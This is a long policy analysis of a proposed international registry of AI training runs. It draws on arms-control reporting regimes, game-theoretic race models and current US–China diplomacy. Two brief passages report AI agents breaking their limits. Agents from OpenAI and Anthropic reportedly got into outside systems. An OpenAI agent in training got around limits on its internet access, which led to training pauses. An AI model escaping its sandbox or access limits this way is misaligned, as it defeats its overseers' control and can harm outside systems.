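Much of the earlier fall came from countries with nothing to report. A government that hasn't bought or sold any major weapons can still file a "nil report" saying so. Such reports made up 59% of submissions in 2000 to 2003 but only 10% for 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*. UNODA now accepts a rolling nil report, valid for three years, from countries that expect no trade in that time.

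A registry of training runs would need nil reports even more, because most countries would have no large runs to declare. If a government files nothing, others can't tell whether it has no runs, forgot the deadline or is hiding something. If it reports that there were none and a run later comes to light, it has made a false statement. Three years between reports is too long for AI, but a one-line yearly report would be a small burden and would at least show whether each government had asked its own companies.

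Countries often give administrative reasons for not reporting. SIPRI's *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (2024) found that when the region's governments did report, they supplied all the required information and useful extra detail. Their officials struggled with short deadlines, staff turnover and a lack of training. Conflict also matters, since SIPRI (2019) found participation particularly low in regions with international tensions. Governments setting up a registry could address the administrative problems fairly cheaply by paying for training and keeping a named contact in each country. They could also let one filing serve several purposes. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty, a binding 2013 agreement, can tick a box to share their annual report with UNODA, and an EU notice about a model could be passed to a registry in the same way.

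Checking is weaker still, because buyers and sellers both report and anyone can compare their entries, but nobody has to explain a difference. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, noticed that Hungary reported importing 100 tanks from Belarus in 1996, while Belarus reported no exports to Hungary. The institute commented that a few discrepancies are healthy, because perfect agreement can mean that the two sides colluded. Larkfield and its chip supplier could also file separately, and requiring them to explain large differences would give the registry an easy check.

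The Register also requires countries to report only trade. Reports on national production and existing stocks are optional, so a country that makes its own tanks can add any number to its army without a required entry. Countries that import their weapons therefore face more scrutiny than those that make them, though the South East Asian officials didn't think this damaged the Register's purpose. The proposed Global Compute Registry has a similar bias against developers that rent their chips.

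Even compulsory reporting can leave large gaps. The Arms Trade Treaty requires annual reports, but by October 2025 only 72 of its roughly 115 members had submitted one for 2024, and 50 of those reports were public. The Stimson Center found that at least five countries, including Poland and the Netherlands, had withheld information about arms for Ukraine, which the treaty allows for security reasons. These omissions concerned the war that most interested other governments. An AI registry with a broad security exemption would probably have similar gaps around military training runs.

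Even the public reports are hard to compare, because treaty members may report either the exports they authorised or those that took place. Of the 22 countries that reported exporting major weapons in 2024, 12 gave actual exports, four gave authorised ones, three gave a mixture and three didn't say which. A licence to export 50 aircraft may lead to 30 deliveries, or none. A registry would have the same problem if some developers reported the compute they had planned and others the compute they had used, so the form should have a separate box for each.

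Participation by the leading countries matters far more than the total number of reports. UNODA estimates that the UN Register of Conventional Arms covers around 90% of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters have reported fairly consistently. The United States, the largest exporter, may now stop reporting. President Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), lists the Register among 31 UN bodies and orders American agencies to stop taking part in them, as far as the law permits. The United States accounted for 42% of major arms exports in 2021 to 2025, according to SIPRI (2026). If all of those exports went unreported, the Register's coverage would fall from 90% to about half. Buyers' reports would make up some of the loss, since the United States sold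 major weapons to 99 states.

Training runs are more concentrated than arms sales, so a registry would be even more vulnerable to the withdrawal of a major country. Dozens of small countries could join without adding a single large run, and if either the United States or China withdrew, the other would have little reason to keep filing. The American decision also shows that a government can leave a voluntary register even when filing takes little effort and reveals little it would otherwise keep secret, since the United States already publishes a good deal about its arms exports under its own laws.

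### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers a report | When it is due | Who sees it | Who checks it | Compliance | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Nearly all nuclear material in peaceful use | Changes within 30 days of the month's end; new plants once the state decides to build | IAEA | IAEA inspectors | Good for declared material; serious disputes with Iran and North Korea | Iraq hid a whole programme; nuclear powers are largely exempt |
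| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yearly amounts, from 1 kg to 200 tonnes depending on the class; almost any amount of warfare agents | Forecast 60 days before the year; results 90 days after it | OPCW and members, under confidentiality rules | OPCW inspectors, above higher amounts for most classes | States destroyed all declared stockpiles | Syria's declaration was incomplete; lists omitted chlorine and, until 2020, Novichok |
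| 1988 launch agreement | Any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | 24 hours before | The other government | Its satellites and radar | Has survived the collapse of other agreements | Plans for a broader system never took effect |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets | Before launch; yearly programme report | Members | Nobody, though satellites see most large launches | Uneven, including by Russia and the United States | China, North Korea and Pakistan stayed out |
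| Russia–China launch agreement | Certain ballistic missile and space launches | Before launch | The other government | Its satellites and radar | Extended in 2020 | China has no equivalent with the United States |
| Vienna Document | 9,000 troops or set numbers of heavy weapons; observers from 13,000 | 42 days before, except for sudden exercises | OSCE members | Observers and up to three inspections a year in each country | Good until about 2011, then much worse | Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops; Russia would not explain its build-up in 2022 |
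| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Imports and exports in seven categories, plus small arms | 31 May of the next year | The public | Nobody | 75 reports in 2025, from 193 members | Participation fell from its 2001 peak; the US has ordered its withdrawal |

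## Would knowing about each other's training runs help rivals cooperate?

A rival government that could read Larkfield's entry in February might use it in four ways:

- for reassurance, if the entry shows a large but ordinary run that calls for no crash programme in reply
- as early warning, if the run is much larger than expected and officials have until June to strengthen their cyber-defences
- as a trigger for talks or tests, if the two governments have agreed that any run above, say, 10^27 FLOP obliges their officials to meet, or to test a saved copy before training ends
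- as a baseline for later limits, since governments that want to cap training runs will need to know how large runs already are

The last use can undermine the other three. Companies have a reason to overstate their past totals if they expect a future cap to depend on them, and a reason not to file if they expect a cap to apply only to companies that filed.

### Two rivals who would rather not race

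Suppose governments A and B each choose between letting their developers work at the present pace and ordering a crash programme. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, on an invented scale.

| | B keeps pace | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps pace | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| A rushes | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both governments like the top left cell best. But a government that expects the other to rush does better by rushing too, because it gets 4 instead of 0. Keeping pace is the better choice for A only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above four in seven. At even odds, keeping pace is worth 5 on average and rushing is worth 5.5, so A rushes. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 4 each.

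A shared record could prevent this even if it were far from perfect. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be keeping pace or running a crash programme, and a crash programme would have a 50% chance of being declared by B or found by inspectors. If neither happens, A's confidence that B is keeping pace rises to 67%, and keeping pace becomes the better choice for A too. In this example, checks that exposed just over a quarter of secret programmes would be enough. Both governments have to see the record, though, because A also needs to know that B is reassured, and separate private intelligence reports would not show that.

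Companies can face a similar problem. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing AI firms. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't properly observe whether the others have stopped, the model becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the others will quit first.

### Two rivals who are level

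Notice can also do harm. Suppose both governments are already competing, and each chooses between testing a new model fully and cutting the tests short to gain a few weeks. If the two are level, the payoffs are:

| | B tests fully | B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A cuts tests | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Here each government gains 2 points by cutting tests, whatever the other does, so both cut them and each scores 3. If one government is far ahead, saving a few weeks by cutting tests can't change who wins. Full testing is then worth 6 points on average, and a government that cuts its tests loses 3 points because an accident becomes more likely.

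Without a registry, neither government knows whether they are level. If both put the chance at 30%, cutting tests isn't worth the risk, so both test fully and score 6. If they learn the truth from a registry, they race by cutting tests in the 30% of cases where they are level, and their average score falls to 5.1.

The result reverses if both governments start out believing that the chance they are level is above 60%. At 70%, for example, they cut tests if there is no registry and score 3. With a registry, they learn in 30% of cases that one of them is far ahead, go back to full testing in those cases, and average 3.9. In this example, a registry helps only governments that would otherwise have cut tests.

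### What the race models found

Two academic models cover the same problem in more detail. In the older one, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0, so at *e* = 1 a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

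If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. Let the leader choose safety *s*. The second team can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the first amount is no larger than the second, which means

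*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 0.8, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5 and runs a 50% risk of disaster. If it is 0.6 ahead, the risk falls to 25%, and with a lead of 0.8 or more it chooses to be completely safe.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when they know nobody's capabilities, not even their own. For two teams with maximum enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the three figures are 50%, 78% and 67%, so full disclosure is safer than private knowledge but still worse than ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams should share information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and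 otherwise keep it to themselves. They concede that secrecy would make it harder to build trust, which reduces risk in their model by lowering enmity.

The model assumes that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. (Trager also proposed the certification of jurisdictions described earlier.) In their version, two states compete and luck plays a part. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

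exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* measures the race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead wins. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 88% when it is 20.

Whether disclosure helps depends largely on decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners barely improves a state's chances, so even rivals who know they are level stay careful. Disclosure then helps by showing weak states, which might otherwise have taken risks, that they are too far behind to catch up. When decisiveness is high, rivals who know they are close cut safety sharply. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, full disclosure becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness (*m*) passes about 6.

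Four historical cases illustrate the theory. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. A credible Soviet declaration might have prevented that race. Accurate information had the opposite effect after Sputnik, which revealed that the two countries were close and led President Eisenhower to speed up a delayed satellite programme. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that know they are far behind mostly don't try to catch up. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons provoked no race because rivals didn't know how far the programme had got.

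Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit the model, so they illustrate it more than they test it. South Africa is an awkward example of a small gap, because its nuclear programme was never close to those of the superpowers. The missile case still seems the most relevant to a registry, because the trouble came from a mistake about numbers, which a declaration could have corrected.

Both models need some care when applied to training runs, because they assume that disclosure reveals each side's true capability, whereas a registry would reveal the planned size of a run. Neither includes negotiation between governments, although bargaining is the main reason to want a registry. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that where agreements are possible, information can help states by letting each make its behaviour depend on the other's. They also found that risk rises when the loser's tests can cause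 a disaster too. AI already seems to be in that position, since agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems this year. In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. The fairly steady relationship between compute and performance suggests that a lead in chips brings a predictable advantage, making the race more decisive. DeepSeek's R1, which roughly matched a leading American model with far less compute, suggests the opposite. Governments' beliefs may matter more than the truth, because a government that thinks a small lead will decide the race will cut corners even if it is wrong.

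*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between pausing completely and racing to superintelligence, which carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. The winner's advantage ranges from 0, where winning brings no lasting benefit, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A front-runner that is sure of the outcome may prefer to race. If nobody can be certain that superintelligence is possible, then under some conditions neither side can count on winning, and pausing can be in each side's own interest. A registry would do little to settle that uncertainty, because it records how much compute developers use, not whether that compute will lead to superintelligence.

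### The price of being seen

Governments that would gain from a shared record may still refuse the checks that make it credible. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states nearly always arm without limits when an agreement could save both sides money. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. Inspections could remove that fear, but Coe and Vaynman think states avoid them because inspectors learn too much.

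An arms-control deal, in their account, has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive, and it must not give the monitoring side a large military advantage. The first condition fails when a state expects to gain more by arming in secret than it expects to lose by being caught. Suppose that in each period a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, and success is worth 20. After a cost of 0.3, the expected gain is 1.7. Suppose also that the deal is worth 5 and spies have a 20% chance of catching an unfinished effort. Because success also reveals the cheating, the state has a 28% chance of losing the deal. Its expected loss is 1.4, so it is better off cheating. If it admits inspectors and the chance of catching an unfinished effort rises to 40%, the expected loss rises to 2.3, and it is better off complying.

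But the inspectors may also learn where the state is vulnerable. The monitoring side will break the deal if that knowledge makes an attack or an arms race look better than keeping it. When no level of access is enough to verify compliance without giving the monitoring side a reason to break the deal, Coe and Vaynman conclude that no agreement is possible, however much both sides dislike the cost of arming.

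They find this trade-off in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide from them, because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

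Large training runs are only partly visible to outsiders, who can often see a big data centre but not what its chips are doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison between missile silos, which are easy to recognise and do not move, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter might make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI clusters fall somewhere in between. One cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, so an inspector checking one training run may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power.

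A registry that limits nothing can work with weaker checks than the agreements Coe and Vaynman studied, because governments have less reason to cheat. A government that hides a run gains surprise, but it could have carried out the same run openly. Disclosure still has disadvantages, which is why the ranges, delays and seals that could keep an entry's details from rivals are so important.

### Daley's case of a US–China agreement

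Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies these arguments to an imaginary agreement that closely resembles a registry. Before the United States or China carried out a training run above a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers, it would have to declare the run and accept monitoring. Laboratories, cloud companies and the owners of large clusters would keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly run secretariat would compare narrow extracts from these records with lists of chips and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

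Daley thinks both governments might want this if each expected the other to keep developing AI, doubted that a small lead would bring a lasting monopoly, and thought that a hurried response to a surprise would do more harm than secrecy would do good. He considers these conditions plausible but doesn't claim that they hold today.

If a large lead does bring a lasting advantage, the leading country has a good reason to refuse a deal on advance notice, because notice gives its rival time to respond and so weakens that advantage. The country that is behind would welcome such a deal for the same reason. The leader would also give away more information than it received in the everyday running of a registry, because whoever trains the most large models files the most entries.

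Daley also argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had argued that states can use the same information to check an agreement and to gain a military advantage. Daley adds that AI makes such information much more revealing. A series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A government also has to consider what its rival might work out from stored reports with the tools available in ten years.

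Fear of spying can set off a cycle. A government that fears spying hands over less data, so the other side becomes less sure that the government is complying and asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying.

The test-ban talks of 1963 show how a technical question can become a political one. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so checking compliance would require inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much spying it feared, and Daley points out that neither came from a scientist's calculation.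 The two governments disagreed about other things too, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

Opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests could also exaggerate genuine doubts. A country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, and opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating. Daley expects the same argument over training runs, with opponents treating every imaginable way of hiding a run as proof that checking is impossible.

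Daley proposes two main remedies. First, monitoring systems should let the inspected country confirm what they collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability. He admits that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state. Second, a jointly trusted panel should test ways of cheating and publish how likely each is to work, so that opponents can't invent a new objection whenever a deal comes close. Experts from many countries did something similar for nuclear explosions before governments agreed a complete ban, but it took two decades, and Daley says AI would need much shorter cycles. He also warns that a system that discovers a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

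His cycle is a plausible account of how talks could fail, but he gives no evidence of how strong the effect would be. The effect should also be weaker for a registry that accepts rough figures and forbids nothing, because there would be fewer breaches to argue over. The 1963 story is also encouraging in one way, since the two governments agreed to ban the tests they could detect from outside, in the air, in space and under water. The equivalent for AI would be to start with runs too large to hide easily, much as launch notices cover missiles that satellites can see.

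### What a registry would have shown about this year's pauses

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some training in the summer and autumn of 2026, and other developers and governments had to rely on the companies' own statements about it. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training exercises for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

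A registry would have helped most with the postponed run. OpenAI would have filed a notice with a start date and then a correction, so rivals would have known that the run existed, roughly how large it would be, and that OpenAI was officially holding it back. Checking that the run hadn't secretly begun would have been harder. On a cluster like Larkfield's, ten days of secret training would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, only 6% of what the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example could do in 14 weeks. Chip accounts drawn up at the end of the 14 weeks might miss it, but a power meter might detect it within a day if the simulations described earlier hold up in practice.

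The other pauses would barely have shown up in a registry. A company that stops for two weeks and then finishes the same run hasn't changed its total compute, so a rule based on 20% changes in compute wouldn't require an amendment, although the registered end date would be wrong. Anthropic changed the content of its training, and could have used just as much compute on safer exercises. OpenAI's September pause covered testing and tool use, which are inference, so a registry of runs wouldn't include them.

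Even a confirmed pause could have had either effect in the payoff tables. A cautious rival might have slowed down as well, while one that thought it was nearly level might have used the two weeks to gain ground. The companies paused without knowing how rivals would react, because they were responding to problems with their own agents and not to an agreement. A registry would matter more for a longer pause that a company could sustain only if its competitors stopped too.

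### Where the politics stands

None of the international initiatives under way in early December 2026 publicly asks for notice of training runs.

| Initiative | Status | What participants would share | Notice of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Dialogue under way; no public confirmation that the channel is working | Warnings of serious incidents; methods of testing models | No |
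| US–China "joint guardrails" | Announced 20 November, without details | Not announced | Not mentioned |
| Call by 22 leaders | Open for signature; creates no institution | Incident reports, with an institution to convene states at capability thresholds | No |
| Paris call | Voluntary; open for signature | Public repository of risk assessments; early warning of incidents | No |

The American and Chinese governments have been moving slowly towards talks for three years. Four people who attended a 2024 meeting in Geneva told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. That November, the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials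 in both capitals.

After the September summit created the dialogue, Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify for the new channel or what each side would tell the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel would probably cover serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Bessent set out plans for the channel on 10 November but, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), didn't say whether it was operating.

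Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency reported that Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the next day but gave no details of what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

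An incident channel could grow to include training runs, but Triolo's point about domestic reporting applies even more strongly to them, because neither country's published rules now require notice of planned runs. Either government might therefore struggle to report them to the other.

In September, 22 leaders signed a call from President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore. According to Hindustan Times (2026), the call asks companies for safety testing and independent evaluation, and governments for a system for sharing reports of serious incidents. It also proposes an institution that would convene governments at capability thresholds, so they would consult late, once there was a model to test. A registry could trigger consultation earlier, based on the size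 of a planned run. The registry and the institution would work well together, with the declaration of a large run prompting tests and the test results prompting the meeting.

The Paris call of 9 November, led by France, comes closest to proposing a shared record. Its signatories said they would develop a public repository of non-sensitive information about risk assessments, in a standard format that makes models comparable, according to Global News. They also want early warning of serious cyber incidents and of people losing control of an AI system. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong, BetaKit reports. The repository would hold information about models, and it could cover training runs too if the signatories added a few fields. But companies usually finish their risk assessments after training, so a field for start dates would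 mostly list runs that had already ended.

Membership is the bigger weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere have signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not. Accounts differ on which other countries have joined. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

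Supporters of these initiatives can point to precedent for starting modestly. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley held on reducing the risk of conflict over AI. It argues that voluntary measures can start small and grow into formal rules, which suits countries that don't trust each other. The workshop's list includes crisis hotlines, sharing of incidents and evaluations, and joint exercises to find weaknesses in models. Notice of training runs isn't among its main recommendations. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to join agreements that reveal much about their capabilities, and that safety work is easier to share because it gives away less about performance. A training run's size and dates clearly give away information about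 performance.

### The case against limits

The American government is the strongest opponent of limits on AI because it believes the United States must stay ahead. Trump has long argued that regulation would slow American innovation and help China. In September he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His November announcement was a change of tone, but Bessent said on the same day that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

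Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said in May that the reasoning was that of a winner-takes-all race, and that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. The dialogue that followed shows that this opposition has softened. But a government that still believes the winner takes everything is like Daley's leader, for whom giving notice is a disadvantage. It also thinks the race is what Emery-Xu and colleagues call highly decisive, and openness between close rivals is most dangerous in such a race.

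Some American officials object for a different reason. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, argued in the Los Angeles Times that talks should start from American national interests. The article says that China repeatedly claims to be behind and wins concessions for that reason, and that the United States then regrets the result, as happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. A registry could repeat this pattern if it required less of countries that were catching up. Applying the same threshold to every country would be simpler and harder to exploit.

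Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Their suspicion is understandable while the United States is restricting the chips China would need to reach the limit. Beijing also seems less interested in the subject, since its public statements emphasise using AI in industry over building the most powerful general model.

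Most of these arguments are about caps, and a registry without a cap would leave both countries free to train whatever they liked. Opponents can reasonably reply that a cap becomes much easier to impose once the registry exists. Negotiators could offer some protection by barring parties from using registry entries to set limits without a new treaty, though a later government could always propose one.

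Notice of training runs could also help the hawks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says American experts find it hard to believe that China isn't pursuing the most powerful AI, and wonder whether its focus on applications conceals a programme in the mountains. A similar American fear, of Soviet missiles in 1957, led to a large and unnecessary build-up. A Chinese declaration that it had no large runs under way would be very useful to Washington if inspectors could check it. But hidden sites are the hardest thing for inspectors to find, and inspections do not appear in any public account of this autumn's talks.
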